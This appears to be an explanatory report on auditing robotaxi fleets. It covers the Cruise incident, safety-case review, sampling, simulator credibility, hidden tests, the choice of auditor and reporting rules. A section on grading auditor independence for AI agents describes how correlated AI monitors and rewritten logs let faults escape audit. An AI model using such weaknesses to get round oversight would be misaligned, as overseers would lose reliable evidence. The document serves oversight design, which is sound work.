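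Cruise had the evidence. Exponent, an engineering consultancy that examined the data for an inquiry Cruise commissioned, found that the software had misclassified the crash as a side impact, for which it was programmed to pull over. The woman's feet and lower legs remained visible to a left-side camera until the final stop, but the software did not track her after the impact. More than 100 employees knew about the dragging before the company met NHTSA officials the next day.

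The California DMV said that Cruise had shown it video only up to the first stop, but Cruise said it had played the whole recording. The law firm Quinn Emanuel, which led the inquiry, concluded that staff had tried to play the full video in several meetings on 3 October, but that poor internet connections had probably kept some officials from seeing it clearly. Staff did not tell officials that the car had dragged the pedestrian, because they expected them to see it in the video. Cruise's first two written reports to NHTSA also omitted the dragging. The DMV heard about it from another agency and received the full footage on 13 October.

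The DMV suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October, and the company soon stopped driverless operations across the country. The California Public Utilities Commission, which licenses paid rides, later imposed a $112,500 penalty. In September 2024 Cruise agreed to pay NHTSA $1.5 million over its incomplete reports. Two months later it admitted to federal prosecutors that it had submitted a false report to influence an investigation, and paid a $500,000 criminal fine under a deferred prosecution agreement. The admission went further than the earlier inquiry Cruise had paid for, in which Quinn Emanuel found no proof that staff meant to deceive regulators.

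The fines came to about $2.1 million, a small sum compared with the more than $10 billion General Motors had spent on the business. Losing the permits and the regulators' trust did far more damage, and General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi service in December 2024.

The recording was intact, and a hash chain would have confirmed that, so a better recorder would not have prevented any of this. An auditor needs the right to take the original file, instead of watching it on a video call, and should check that it runs until the car has stopped for good. If a car pauses for ten seconds after an impact and then moves, a recording that ends seven seconds after the impact omits the second movement, unless that movement triggers another recording. The auditor should also obtain a signed written account of everything the car did, and a list of what each authority received and when.

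### Privacy, trade secrets and access

Full access has drawbacks, and the industry has described several. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation (2026), which represents most manufacturers that sell cars in the United States, supported the global regulation but told NHTSA that the draft allowed "authorized entities" to read the recorder without defining who they were or what legal process they had to follow. It also objected that some data, including location, might be available through the car's entertainment screen. It argued that safety cases and incident analyses would give away years of engineering work if they leaked, and that US litigants could demand them in court.

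It is better to keep times and places in the log and restrict who can use them than to delete them, as the rules for ordinary event recorders do. Without these details, no one could match the log with police and hospital records. The restrictions address a serious privacy concern, because a robotaxi's log can show that someone visited a clinic or spent the night at an address, and its cameras film thousands of passers-by who never agreed to be filmed. A small team can match the records in a secure room and give the auditor only the results, with faces blurred in any footage that leaves the room.

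Trade secrecy is a weak reason to withhold mileage, software version numbers and counts of events from an auditor, because they reveal little about how a system works. A company that withholds them is mainly protecting itself from the audit. It has a stronger reason to protect the model, since a copy could be worth billions, but the auditor doesn't need to take a copy. The company can run replays on its own computers with inputs that the auditor chooses, while the auditor checks that the model's fingerprint matches that of the model on the cars.

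The Alliance asked for disclosure of only the minimum information necessary, confidentiality agreements for everyone with access, and redacted public versions. These terms are reasonable if the auditor decides what is necessary, but an operator making that decision could withhold important information, as happened in the Cruise meetings. In October 2026 the European Commission proposed confidentiality rules for the monitoring data that authorities share under the UN system, so this part of the law may soon become clearer.

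Privacy is also a reason to delete footage once nobody needs it, and a hash chain can allow for that. If the chain contains each video's fingerprint instead of the video itself, the operator can delete the film of an uneventful trip after 90 days without breaking the chain. The auditor can still see that the file existed, and can ask who deleted it and under which rule.

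## How is an audit carried out, step by step?

In one audit cycle, an auditor with complete records fixes the scope and software versions, restates the safety case's claims, chooses samples, examines the safety management system (SMS), recalculates the operator's figures from raw data, replays selected events, runs confirmatory tests, grades the findings and reports, in that order. Much of the method can come from EU Regulation 2022/1426, although the European Commission wrote it mainly for approving vehicles before they enter service. The example of a hypothetical fleet of 300 robotaxis in a European city shows how the steps connect.

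### Fixing the scope

The audit of the invented fleet covers April to June, when every car ran version 8.2 of the software. The auditor records the version, the maps, the operational design domain (ODD) and the number of remote assistants on each shift, because a change in any of them could affect how the cars perform. Under EU rules, the software that matters for approval has an identification number, but the manufacturer defines it, so the auditor also takes a fingerprint of the files on several cars.

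The audit plan also sets the limits. For example, when the cars turn right across a cycle lane with a moving cyclist nearby, they may make a cyclist brake or swerve in at most 0.5% of turns. The same limit applies to any group of cyclists that the auditor names before seeing the results.

*Tests and Audit Requirements*, by Régnier, Girard-Satabin and colleagues, explains how to define the scope when a system relies on AI. The report comes from PRISSMA, a French project that worked on evaluation and audit protocols for automated transport from 2021 to 2024. They want the scope to name the system's mission and its AI components, divide the checks between audit, tests on open roads, tests in a controlled environment and simulation, and justify anything it leaves out. They also treat the vehicle as one part of a larger system that includes the people and equipment supervising it.

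A PRISSMA trial of a shuttle in the Paris2Connect project shows how a scope can become too narrow. The trial's ODD excluded roundabouts, with the remark that the test track had none. That is reasonable for a trial, but in a commercial service the auditor has to compare the scope with where the vehicles actually drive, or the audit will leave out whatever is hard to test.

### Attacking the safety case

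To test a safety case, the auditor writes out its tree of claims with the argument and evidence behind each one. This is one branch of the invented operator's tree:

- Claim: cars turning right across a cycle lane make a cyclist brake or swerve in at most 0.5% of turns.
  - Argument: they will meet this limit if they detect the cyclist in time and correctly predict when the cyclist will reach the crossing point.
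    - Claim: the cars detect cyclists in time.
      - Evidence: reviewers checked 20,000 recorded turns by version 7.9.
    - Claim: the cars predict the arrival time correctly.
      - Evidence: 50,000 simulated turns, with cyclists riding at 10 to 20 km/h.

For each piece of evidence, the auditor asks what else must be true for it to support the claim. The simulated turns support the claim about arrival times only if no cyclist rides faster than 20 km/h, an assumption the operator never stated. Electric bicycles in the EU can assist their riders up to 25 km/h, and a tenth of the cyclists in the fleet's logs ride faster than 20 km/h.

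Suppose the car needs 3 seconds to clear the cycle lane, and a cyclist is 18 metres from the crossing point when the car starts to turn. At 15 km/h the cyclist arrives after 4.3 seconds, after the car has cleared the lane. At 25 km/h the cyclist arrives after 2.6 seconds and has to brake or swerve.

The evidence on detection is out of date because the reviewers watched version 7.9, and version 8.2 has a new perception model. The operator can repeat the review with version 8.2. It can instead show that the change could not have affected how the cars detect cyclists, but this is difficult with a model that learned from data.

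A missing hazard is harder to notice, because the tree can look complete without it. This tree, for example, doesn't cover a second cyclist hidden behind the first. Auditors find such gaps by comparing the tree with outside sources, such as complaints, police reports, other companies' recalls and official lists of hazards. The list in the EU regulation includes mistakes by remote operators, lost connections and poor maintenance.

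The top-level claim needs the same scrutiny. Ciuffo, Dona and colleagues (2024), in *Interpretation of EU Regulation 2022/1426*, explain that the manufacturer chooses which transport service its vehicle is compared with under EU rules, and estimates that service's current risk. A robotaxi company might give itself an easier target by choosing late-night taxis rather than daytime ones.

Under the EU regulation, the approval authority spot-checks whether the safety argument is understandable, logical and reflected in what the vehicle does. Spot checks are sensible for such a long document, provided that the auditor chooses which branches of the argument to check. A standard checklist would be a poor substitute. Under proposed UN guidance, summarised by GlobalAutoRegs, each safety case must fit its own system and assessors should judge it on its merits.

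### Choosing what to watch

In the three months, the invented fleet made 100,000 right turns with a moving cyclist nearby. Nobody will watch them all, so the auditor has to choose which to review. A random sample lets the auditor estimate how often the cars fail. A risk-based sample, drawn from the situations that look most dangerous, reveals more faults for the same effort but is a poor guide to the overall failure rate.

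The auditor wants both, and splits the turns by the cyclist's speed because of the unstated assumption. About 10,000 turns involved a cyclist riding faster than 20 km/h, and about 90,000 involved a slower one. Reviewers watch 3,000 randomly chosen turns from each group, which comes to about 33 hours of footage at 20 seconds a turn.

| Cyclist's speed | Turns in the period | Turns reviewed | Failures found | Failure rate |
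|---|---|---|---|---|
| Over 20 km/h | 10,000 | 3,000 | 36 | 1.2% |
| 20 km/h or less | 90,000 | 3,000 | 3 | 0.1% |

Simply adding the two samples together gives 39 failures in 6,000 turns, or 0.65%, which is above the limit of 0.5%. That figure is wrong, because fast cyclists make up half of the sample and only a tenth of the traffic. Weighting each group by its share of the traffic gives

0.1 × 1.2% + 0.9 × 0.1% = 0.21%.

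The fleet's overall failure rate is therefore within the limit, but its failure rate with fast cyclists is more than double the limit. Even allowing for chance, the rate with fast cyclists is probably between 0.8% and 1.7%.

A simple random sample of 6,000 turns would also have produced an overall rate of about 0.21%. But it would have contained only about 600 fast cyclists and about seven failures involving them, and it is hard to find a cause from so few failures. The weights work only if the auditor knows the size of each group and samples at random within it. If the reviewers had watched only the turns that led to complaints, no weighting could have recovered the rate.

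### Examining the safety management system

While the reviewers watch footage, other members of the team examine the SMS. The EU regulation requires a manufacturer to show that its safety processes, training and tools are in place, up to date and in use. Documents can show that a process exists. For example, the invented operator has a written rule that every complaint from another road user must reach the safety team within 24 hours.

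Interviews show whether people know the rule and how they apply it. The auditor should interview managers and the staff who do the work separately, because differences between their accounts are often the most useful result. Here the head of safety describes the 24-hour rule correctly, but two customer service agents say they forward a complaint only if the car touched someone.

The auditor then traces individual incidents to see what actually happened, taking 20 complaints from the period and following each one through emails, tickets and meeting notes. Only 13 reached the safety team. One of the other seven came from a cyclist who had to brake when a car turned across her in May, and an agent closed it the same day as "no contact". The auditor can also trace a decision back to the evidence for it, and the release of version 8.2 is a good place to start.

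Auditors shouldn't expect one accepted test of readiness behind such a release. *In the Driver's Seat* (Song, Gao and colleagues, 2026) reports interviews with nine practitioners from nine companies in six countries about how they test automated driving. None of the companies relied on a single threshold, and the practitioners combined requirements, measures of how many situations they had covered, crash and success rates, certification results and comparisons with human drivers. One described releasing software in stages, with a mileage target for each. Two said they relied partly on engineering experience when it was unclear whether they had tested enough, and two said time and resources affected how much they tested.

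The study interviewed only nine people, seven of them recruited through people the researchers already knew, and one employee can't speak for a whole company. Still, the interviewees had no generally effective answer to what counts as "safe enough", and more testing would not provide one. An auditor should therefore ask for the acceptance criteria that the operator wrote before testing version 8.2, the test results, the name of whoever approved any exception, and the release deadline. If the criteria are dated after the results, the operator may have written them to fit.

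Responsibility for these processes extends beyond the manufacturer's own staff. In March 2026 the European Commission widened the supplier clause in its regulation to cover every organisation that helps develop, make or deploy the system, including service providers. If a contractor employs the remote assistants or answers the complaints, the auditor should trace incidents through the contractor's records too.

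A well-run process does not prove that the cars drive well. The invented safety team meets every week and analyses every failure on its list within five days. But a program draws up that list, and if it misses most of the failures, the team never examines them. A disorganised company can also run a safe fleet for a while because its software is good or its streets are easy. The SMS mainly indicates how likely the operator is to find and correct the next fault. The auditor has to go back to the driving data to learn how the cars perform now.

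### Recalculating the operator's figures

The hypothetical operator reported 60 failures in 120,000 turns, or 0.05%, for the same three months. The auditor estimated a rate of 0.21% from the footage, about four times as high.

To find out why, the auditor writes a new program that starts from the recorded positions of cars and cyclists, because rerunning the operator's program would only reproduce its mistakes. The new program finds 100,000 turns with a moving cyclist. The operator's program had also counted 20,000 turns where the bicycles were locked to racks, so its denominator was too large.

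The numerator has a bigger error, because the operator's program counted a failure only if the car came within a metre of the cyclist. When a cyclist braked early and stayed further away, the program classed the turn as a success. The operator recorded 60 of about 210 failures. The safety team's weekly list came from the same program.

Under EU rules, manufacturers send authorities yearly figures as totals per hour or kilometre, which aren't enough to recalculate a rate per encounter. But authorities may request the supporting data, and the regulation says that manufacturers should declare any processing they applied beforehand. An auditor should read that declaration closely, because a filter that removes harmless events can easily remove harmful ones.

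### Would the new version have acted differently?

On 20 July, in the middle of the audit, the operator installs version 8.3 and says it solves the problem. The auditor can test this by replaying recorded turns through the new software. The results for the 36 failures with fast cyclists look encouraging, because version 8.3 waits in 30 and turns too early in only 6. The operator announces an 83% improvement.

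That figure is misleading because the auditor chose those 36 turns for having failures by version 8.2, so version 8.3 could not do worse on them. To check whether version 8.3 fails where version 8.2 succeeded, the auditor replays 1,000 randomly chosen turns in which version 8.2 dealt correctly with a fast cyclist. Version 8.3 fails in 4 of them.

Version 8.2 failed in about 120 of the 10,000 turns with fast cyclists. On these results, version 8.3 would fail in about 20 of the same 120, and in about 40 of the 9,880 that version 8.2 handled correctly. That total of 60 failures, or 0.6%, is roughly half the previous rate but still above the limit. The operator has therefore not shown that it has solved the problem. It may have done so, because the estimate depends on only ten failures and the true rate could be anywhere from about 0.2% to a little over 1%.

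The replay must use the software exactly as it runs on the car. An engineer told Song and colleagues that a model can behave differently after developers compress it and install it on a vehicle's computer, where memory and processing time are limited. A replay on the developers' own machines might therefore test a model that behaves slightly differently from the one on the car.

Other road users are harder to replay, because their recorded behaviour was partly a response to the old software. In the recording, the cyclist brakes because version 8.2 cut across her. If version 8.3 waits, the recorded cyclist still brakes, though she no longer has a reason to. If it turns a second later instead, nobody knows what she would have done. To judge anything after the car's first decision, someone has to simulate a cyclist who reacts. The verdict then depends partly on how the simulated cyclist behaves,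 since one who always brakes in time can make unsafe software look safe.

### When to believe a simulator

Annex III of EU Regulation 2022/1426 sets out how a manufacturer must show that its simulator is credible. The March 2026 amendment left this part unchanged.

Data pedigree concerns where the simulator's data came from. The manufacturer must document the data, show that they cover the functions it wants to simulate, and explain how engineers fitted the model to them. The invented operator built its simulated cyclists from recordings of people riding at up to 20 km/h. That explains the speeds in its safety case and means the auditor has no reason to trust the simulator at 25 km/h.

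Verification means checking whether the program calculates what its designers intended. The manufacturer has to check the code, estimate numerical errors and vary the inputs to find which ones affect the result most. If a simulator updates every 0.1 seconds, a cyclist at 25 km/h moves about 0.7 metres between updates, and the program may miss the moment when the car was closest to the cyclist. An auditor can halve the interval and see whether the result changes.

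Validation compares the simulator with reality. Engineers might drive 40 right turns on a test track, repeat them in simulation and compare when the car begins to brake. A close match would support using the simulator to study braking, but it would not show that the simulated camera images are realistic. Several people whom Song and colleagues interviewed said that a simulator can be good enough for testing how a car plans its route through traffic but unsuitable for testing what it perceives. Shadows and reflections are particularly hard to reproduce.

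The manufacturer must also estimate the uncertainty in the model's inputs, parameters and structure, and work out how much uncertainty these cause in the result. Suppose the rule requires a gap of at least 0.5 metres, and a simulated car passes 0.8 metres from a cyclist, but that result could be wrong by 0.5 metres either way. The real gap might be only 0.3 metres, so the simulation has not shown that the car meets the rule. The regulation calls for manufacturers to add safety margins to account for this uncertainty.

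These are good tests, but the manufacturer sets and justifies the accuracy its own simulator has to reach. An auditor should ask whether that accuracy is sufficient for the particular decision. A braking error of 0.3 seconds may be acceptable when estimating journey times but could decide whether a fast cyclist gets hurt. The regulation also bars an authority from approving a vehicle on simulations alone and allows it to run physical tests to check the simulator.

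The UN rules are developing similarly. GlobalAutoRegs' *Draft Guidance and Interpretation Document for the ADS Regulations* covers simulator credibility and confirmatory testing. According to GlobalAutoRegs, a later version was submitted to the November 2026 session of the World Forum for Harmonization of Vehicle Regulations. A separate June proposal, also listed by GlobalAutoRegs, would have manufacturers document the scope and limitations of each simulator.

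### Tests that the developer has not seen

Confirmatory tests use real vehicles to check the operator's evidence. The EU regulation sets a minimum list of scenarios, including one that is almost the case at issue here, in which the automated vehicle turns right across the path of a cyclist riding in the same direction at 15 km/h. A developer who knows this scenario can adjust the software until it passes, perhaps without improving how it responds to cyclists riding at 25 km/h.

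Some scenarios should remain secret until the test, because a pass on an unfamiliar scenario is better evidence of how the system will handle the many situations that nobody will ever test. EU rules allow some surprise, because the authority chooses the combinations of speed, position and road layout. Guidance from the European Commission (2025) covers these tests in more detail.

The UN discussions have moved towards similar powers. In April 2026 SAE, an engineering standards body, proposed that assessors could identify scenarios missing from a manufacturer's evidence, ask for more tests and vary the conditions, according to GlobalAutoRegs. The power to vary the conditions is especially valuable because the manufacturer would learn of the missing scenario before producing the new evidence. A European Commission proposal from the same month, also summarised by GlobalAutoRegs, would let assessors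 choose scenarios from the claims in the safety case and test inside the ODD, at its edge or beyond it. Tests beyond the ODD show whether a car detects that it should not be driving there.

The auditor should keep each test scenario secret beforehand and disclose it in full afterwards, because developers can't correct a failure they can't reproduce. EU rules already require the authority to record its test settings in enough detail for someone to repeat the test. Once disclosed, a scenario is much less useful as a surprise test, so auditors need a steady supply of new ones. Hidden tests should demand only what the published rules require.

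For the invented fleet, the auditor uses a dummy cyclist that starts 18 metres from the crossing point. Version 8.2 passes all ten runs at 15 km/h but fails nine of ten at 25 km/h. Version 8.3 fails two of ten at 25 km/h. The track test is more useful for finding the cause of failures than for estimating their rate, since a car that fails one time in four still has about a 6% chance of passing ten runs in a row.

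Régnier and colleagues include border analysis, a search for the boundary between passing and failing, among their methods for covering the range of possible scenarios. The auditor tries cyclist speeds between 15 and 25 km/h and finds that version 8.2 starts to fail just above 21. That is close to the highest speed in the operator's simulations, so the auditor asks to see how the software predicts a cyclist's arrival. Version 8.2 assumes that every cyclist rides at 20 km/h. Version 8.3 instead estimates each cyclist's speed, sometimes too low, which explains why it fails in some turns that version 8.2 handled correctly.

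### Grading and reporting the finding

The auditor should define the grades in the audit plan, because an operator will argue about them once it knows the result. The EU regulation makes an authority withdraw an SMS certificate over "major non-conformities" that the manufacturer does not immediately address, but its list of definitions doesn't include that term. A workable scale might look like this:

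| Grade | When it applies |
|---|---|
| Critical | Serious injury is likely before an ordinary correction could take effect, or the operator has falsified evidence |
| Major | The system exceeds a limit in the audit plan, or the operator's monitoring would miss a serious fault |
| Minor | Someone has departed from a procedure or record requirement, without putting a safety claim in doubt |
| Observation | Nothing has failed yet, but a weakness could cause a failure later |

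The operator argues for a "minor" rating because the fleet's overall rate of 0.21% is well within the limit and nobody was hurt. The auditor replies that the plan applied the limit to any group named in advance, including fast cyclists. The operator's own monitoring also missed about 150 of the 210 failures, and either reason is enough for a "major" rating.

There is a reasonable case for "critical". Police and hospital records show no collision in any of the 210 or so failures, but this is consistent with up to 1.4% of them ending in one, or about three every three months. The auditor decides on "major" because version 8.3 has already lowered the risk, and explains in the report how close the decision was. The finding reads:

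> This is a major finding. During right turns, version 8.2 made 1.2% of cyclists riding faster than 20 km/h brake or swerve (95% interval 0.8% to 1.7%), which is above the limit of 0.5%. The software treated every cyclist as riding at 20 km/h. The operator's monitoring missed about 70% of failures involving cyclists of all speeds. Version 8.3 roughly halves the rate for fast cyclists, but the evidence does not show that it meets the limit.

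The EU regulation's model report is a useful template for the rest. For each test, it has entries for the purpose, conditions, measurements, pass criteria, results, and a comparison with what the manufacturer had said. It also has an entry for why the assessor chose those scenarios, and the regulation requires a list of the exact document versions the assessor inspected. The template has no separate entry for statistical uncertainty or missing records, so an auditor of a fleet in service should add entries for both.

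The auditor should give the operator a chance to correct factual errors before the report is published. If the operator shows that reviewers mistook a pedestrian pushing a bicycle for a cyclist, the auditor changes the count and recalculates the rate. The auditor keeps the earlier draft and a record of every change the operator requested, so anyone who reviews the audit later can see whether the facts changed or only the wording.

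## Who should audit, how often, and what should trigger an extra audit?

The operator of the invented fleet wanted a "minor" rating, and the auditor refused. An auditor who depended on that operator for next year's contract might have agreed. Timing also affects the result, since an audit that ended in March would have examined the software in use before version 8.2.

### Four possible auditors

The auditor could be the operator's own staff, a private firm that the operator pays, a technical service that the authority appoints, or the state. *Public vs Private Bodies* (Stein, Gandhi and colleagues, 2024) compares similar types of auditor for the most advanced AI models, drawing on nine American and European auditing systems in fields such as aviation and nuclear power. The table compares auditors for a robotaxi fleet using much the same criteria.

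| Auditor | Access | Skill | Independence | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Operator's own staff | Immediate and nearly complete | Know the system best, but may share its designers' assumptions | Weakest, because managers control their pay and careers | Lowest |
| Private firm paid by the operator | Whatever the contract allows | Can hire specialists quickly | Limited, because the firm wants the next contract | Moderate, and the operator pays |
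| Technical service appointed by the authority | Backed by the authority's legal powers | Strong on vehicle testing, often newer to machine learning | Better, if the manufacturer can neither choose nor pay it | Moderate, with slower appointments |
| The state | Broadest, if the law grants it | Has to compete with private salaries | Strongest against the company, but open to political pressure | Highest for the public, unless operators pay a levy |

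The third type is common in Europe, where approval authorities designate technical services, such as Germany's TÜV companies, to test and inspect vehicles. Under the European Commission's rules, either the authority or its technical service can assess an automated vehicle. The manufacturer usually picks the service and pays its fees, so official appointment only partly removes the conflict of interest. Stein and colleagues add that many publicly appointed auditors also do consulting work, which creates further conflicts.

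A study of auditing in several industries found that public bodies do more of the auditing where the risks are severe or uncertain, where checking is expensive or involves sensitive information, and where a few companies dominate. Robotaxis fit most of that description. To audit them, the state would need engineers as well as inspectors of procedures. At the US Food and Drug Administration, which assesses complex products directly, technical specialists make up more than 70% of auditing teams. The study describes who audits in each industry but doesn't measure whose audits work best.

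The work of an audit can be divided among several parties. At American nuclear plants, public bodies and plant staff both collect evidence about cybersecurity, but only public bodies judge it. A similar division would suit a large robotaxi fleet. The operator's staff would supply the data, specialists appointed by the authority would draw the samples and recalculate the figures, and the authority would set the limits and decide the grade.

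How the specialists get paid matters at least as much as who they are. In an experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat, published in 2013, the economist Esther Duflo and three colleagues changed the system under which factories chose and paid their own pollution auditors. They assigned auditors to factories at random, had a central fund pay them a fixed fee, and let them know that someone might repeat their measurements. These auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory met the limit, and the factories polluted less. The experiment doesn't show which change mattered most, but a transport authority could copy them all by charging operators a levy and assigning the auditors itself.

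### The 2021 proposal for independent audits

*Governing AI Safety through Independent Audits*, a 2021 paper by Falco, Shneiderman and 18 colleagues, argued that the many published sets of AI principles gave little practical help, and that independent audits could make some of them enforceable. The group came from universities, industry and government, and included Christopher Hart, a former chairman of the National Transportation Safety Board.

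The audit has three parts. Before launch, the developer assesses what could go wrong and how to reduce each risk, then updates the assessment as conditions change. Once the system is in service, a recorder like an aircraft's black box logs failures and near misses. The auditor also checks that the system follows local rules, so a robotaxi company might have to meet both a national standard and extra state or regional requirements.

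The audit trail has to extend beyond the car. Falco and colleagues give the example of a garage that repairs a flat tyre and knocks the sensors out of alignment, which later causes a crash. Investigators can trace the cause only if the records show everyone who worked on the vehicle.

The proposal would turn laws and good practice into pass-or-fail rules for companies, much as accounting standards do. Insurers could refuse cover without an audit, courts could treat an audit as part of reasonable care, and agencies could require audits or reward them with tax relief. The group prefers incentives while regulators are still learning about the risks.

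Financial auditing is an awkward model for auditing AI because auditors can have a financial reason to be lenient. In 2000, the year before it collapsed, the energy company Enron paid its auditor, Arthur Andersen, more for other services than for the audit. Falco and colleagues treat Enron as an exception to a trustworthy system. They suggest licensing auditors and punishing dishonest ones, but this would do more to deter lying than to deter leniency, since a lenient auditor can usually defend each judgement separately.

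Yes-or-no rules also go out of date. *The Necessity of AI Audit Standards Boards* (Manheim, Martin and colleagues, 2024) argues that fixed standards for AI can do harm because they multiply, contradict each other and lag behind the technology. A company that passes an obsolete test can still advertise the result. The paper proposes a permanent board, like those in accounting and nuclear safety, to keep revising the methods.

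The UN's vehicle experts already do part of this job. They met in Sydney in October 2026 to plan changes to Regulation No. 185, more than three months before the regulation could take effect. Frequent revision has a drawback, because nobody can tell whether a fleet improved if the measure changed between two audits. A board could avoid this by requiring both the old and new measures for one cycle. The board would also need members the industry doesn't pay, and Manheim and colleagues themselves cite the capture of drug regulation as a warning.

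The most common complaint about audits is that they only check paperwork. EU rules come close to requiring this when an authority assesses the team that runs a manufacturer's simulator. The authority has to rely on the manufacturer's account of how it applies a quality standard such as ISO 9001, and may not substitute its own judgement of the team's expertise. Manheim and colleagues want auditors to examine the whole development process as well as the finished product, which is sensible for software that keeps changing, but such an audit can easily become a review of documents about the process. Auditors can also check other evidence. In aviation, assessors ask employees how they see the company's safety culture, and an auditor of robotaxis can trace actual complaints and recalculate the company's figures.

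### The warning from the Boeing 737 MAX

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has long authorised aircraft manufacturers' employees to approve parts of a design on its behalf, because it has too few engineers to check everything. These delegates are highly skilled, have excellent access and cost taxpayers little, but the manufacturer pays their salaries.

The FAA left much of the assessment of MCAS, a new software function on the 737 MAX, to Boeing. MCAS could push the aircraft's nose down when a single sensor indicated that the nose was too high. During development, Boeing increased how far MCAS could move the tail's stabiliser at a time from 0.6 to 2.5 degrees, and key FAA officials did not learn of the change. False sensor readings activated MCAS on two flights, in October 2018 and March 2019, and the crashes killed 346 people. An international review led by Hart concluded that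 the FAA had known too little about MCAS to assess it independently. A congressional inquiry later reported that 39% of the Boeing delegates who answered a 2016 company survey had perceived undue pressure.

In December 2020 Congress kept delegation but tightened it. Boeing had previously chosen its own delegates. The FAA must now approve each one individually and assign its own staff to advise them. Before the agency delegates safety findings on critical systems, it must check the manufacturer's assumptions about how pilots will react. The law also bars managers from interfering with delegates' work.

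These changes reduced the conflict of interest without removing it. In February 2024 an expert panel created by the same law found that Boeing's managers could still retaliate against delegates through pay and furlough rankings. In 2019 the FAA had also taken back responsibility for issuing the final certificate for each new 737 MAX. In September 2025 it let Boeing resume issuing certificates for some aircraft, alternating weeks with the FAA's own inspectors. An authority that relies on private auditors for robotaxis could similarly repeat a random tenth of their checks and compare the results.

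### Grading independence

Boeing's delegates formally represented the FAA, which shows why "independent" is too crude a label. *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* (Ghanem and Al-Bander, 2026) proposes three separate scores, each from 0 to 3. The paper is about AI agents, programs that carry out tasks with little supervision, but its scales also fit a robotaxi.

| Mark | Who controls the auditor? | What do the auditor's tools share with the system? | Who could have altered the evidence? |
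|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | The people or system under audit | The same AI model and supporting software | Anyone, because it is the system's own account |
| 1 | A second team in the same organisation | Some supporting software, with a different model version | The company that keeps the logs |
| 2 | An outside firm that the company pays | At most a cloud provider | Nobody undetected, once an outsider holds a fingerprint of the signed record |
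| 3 | A third party that appoints and pays the auditor | No AI component | Nobody undetected, because secure hardware proves which software made the record |

The overall grade is the lowest of the three marks, on the argument that one weak point is enough to get an undeserved pass. A captured auditor will approve a system regardless of the evidence, and a falsified log can mislead even an honest auditor.

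Suppose a state agency audits a robotaxi company with human reviewers and simple programs of its own, but relies on the company's logs. The audit scores 3 for control, 3 for tools and 1 for evidence, so its grade is 1, the lowest of the three. If a private firm that the company pays did the same work, the control score would drop to 2, but the grade would still be 1. Either audit's grade would rise to 2 if the company signed its records and sent their fingerprints to an outside body every night.

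Ghanem and Al-Bander calculated how such differences could affect audits of an AI agent that checks invoices. An audit with marks of 3, 3 and 1 catches 86% of one kind of fault and all of another, because both leave traces in ordinary logs. It catches no cases where someone later rewrites the log. With tamper-evident records, it catches at least 86% of every kind of fault in the model. The figures come from assumed probabilities, not measurements, so the pattern is more useful than the percentages.

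The middle column matters when auditors use AI to watch footage. Suppose the car's software and the reviewing software each miss a proportion *p* of cyclists on unlit roads, and their misses have a correlation of *ρ*. The chance that both miss the same cyclist is

*p*² + *ρp*(1 − *p*).

If *p* is 10%, the two together miss 1% of cyclists when their errors are unrelated, 5.5% when the correlation is 0.5, and 10% when it is 1, which means the reviewer adds nothing. Adding more reviewing models helps little, because *n* models are equivalent to only *n*/(1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*) independent ones. At a correlation of 0.5, ten models are equivalent to 1.8 independent ones, and no number of models is equivalent to more than 2. In the invoice model, an internal team with unrelated tools and protected records catches at least 52% of each kind of fault, compared with 9% for an outside firm that uses the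 company's own family of AI models.

The lowest-mark rule assumes that a 1 on one scale is as bad as a 1 on another, which Ghanem and Al-Bander concede nobody has established. In their calculations, audits with an overall grade of 1 catch from none to 52% of the hardest kind of fault. An auditor should therefore publish all three marks. None of them covers completeness, because a genuine record can be partial. Officials in the Cruise case, for example, needed the whole video, not just an authentic part of it. Ghanem and Al-Bander propose that each important record include whether the observation finished, what it was drawn from and what it left out.

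### What the EU requires, and when

EU rules set three reporting deadlines for manufacturers. They must notify authorities "without delay" of any safety-critical occurrence. They have one month to report certain other occurrences that they need to remedy. Every year, they must also send a performance report to the authority that approved the vehicle. It must show that the vehicles' performance is consistent with the pre-launch assessment and that they still meet the requirements, and explain how the manufacturer has dealt with any significant new safety problem.

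An occurrence is critical if the automated driving system (ADS) was engaged at the time of a collision in which someone needed medical assistance, an airbag deployed in any vehicle involved, or damage exceeded "a certain threshold". The regulation doesn't give a figure for that threshold. Its full list of reportable occurrences follows.

| Occurrence | Within one month | Yearly |
|---|---|---|
| Safety-critical occurrences known to the manufacturer | Yes | Yes |
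| Operation outside the operational design domain (ODD) | Yes | Yes |
| Failure to reach a minimal risk condition when necessary | Yes | Yes |
| New safety-relevant scenarios | Only if the manufacturer made changes to address a significant new safety problem involving unreasonable risk | Yes |
| Communication problems, where safety depends on a connection | No | Yes |
| Cybersecurity | No | Yes |
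| Interaction with a remote operator over major failures | No | Yes |
| Errors or misuse by users | No | Yes |
| Failures that lead the system to ask an operator to intervene | No | Yes |
| Maintenance and repair problems | No | Yes |
| Unauthorised modifications | No | Yes |

Authorities learn of severe events quickly under this scheme, but they may not learn of warning signs as soon. If a European fleet drove into closed lanes as Waymo's did, without hitting anyone, none of the incidents would count as critical. The one-month deadline would apply if the closed lanes were outside the ODD, or once the manufacturer had changed the software to fix a significant safety problem. Otherwise the authority might not learn of the incidents until the yearly report. The text also doesn't specify whether the month starts when the event happens or when the manufacturer discovers it.

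The deadlines in UN Regulation No. 185 are not yet binding. Manufacturers should take the intervals for reporting and for safety management system (SMS) audits from the adopted text, since the EU's may differ, and watch for amendments. According to GlobalAutoRegs, the European Commission proposed in October common provisions for SMS audits, measurable criteria for each class of occurrence and a clearer split of duties between manufacturers and fleet operators. Britain objected that the definition of a critical occurrence was logically inconsistent and that the reporting templates had missing rows and undefined units. Until the experts settle such points, two manufacturers could count the same events differently.

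Germany and Britain proposed in May that the older Regulation No. 157 should require manufacturers to prove at least every three years that their SMS still complies, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R157* (2026). Three years may be reasonable for checking an organisation's procedures, but a fleet that installs new software every month would go through 36 versions in that time.

### Exposure, change and the calendar

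A yearly audit protects people very unevenly, because fleets differ so much in size. If a system's injury crash rate rises from *λ*₀ to *λ*₁ just after an audit, the expected number of extra crashes before the next one is

(*λ*₁ − *λ*₀) × miles driven between audits.

Waymo drives about 312 million miles a year at its present pace and has 0.67 injury crashes per million miles. If that rate doubled unnoticed, it would have about 209 extra injury crashes in a year. To keep the extra crashes to no more than 20, an authority would need to check every 30 million miles, or about every five weeks. A start-up with 50 cars that each drive 30,000 miles a year would take 20 years to drive that far.

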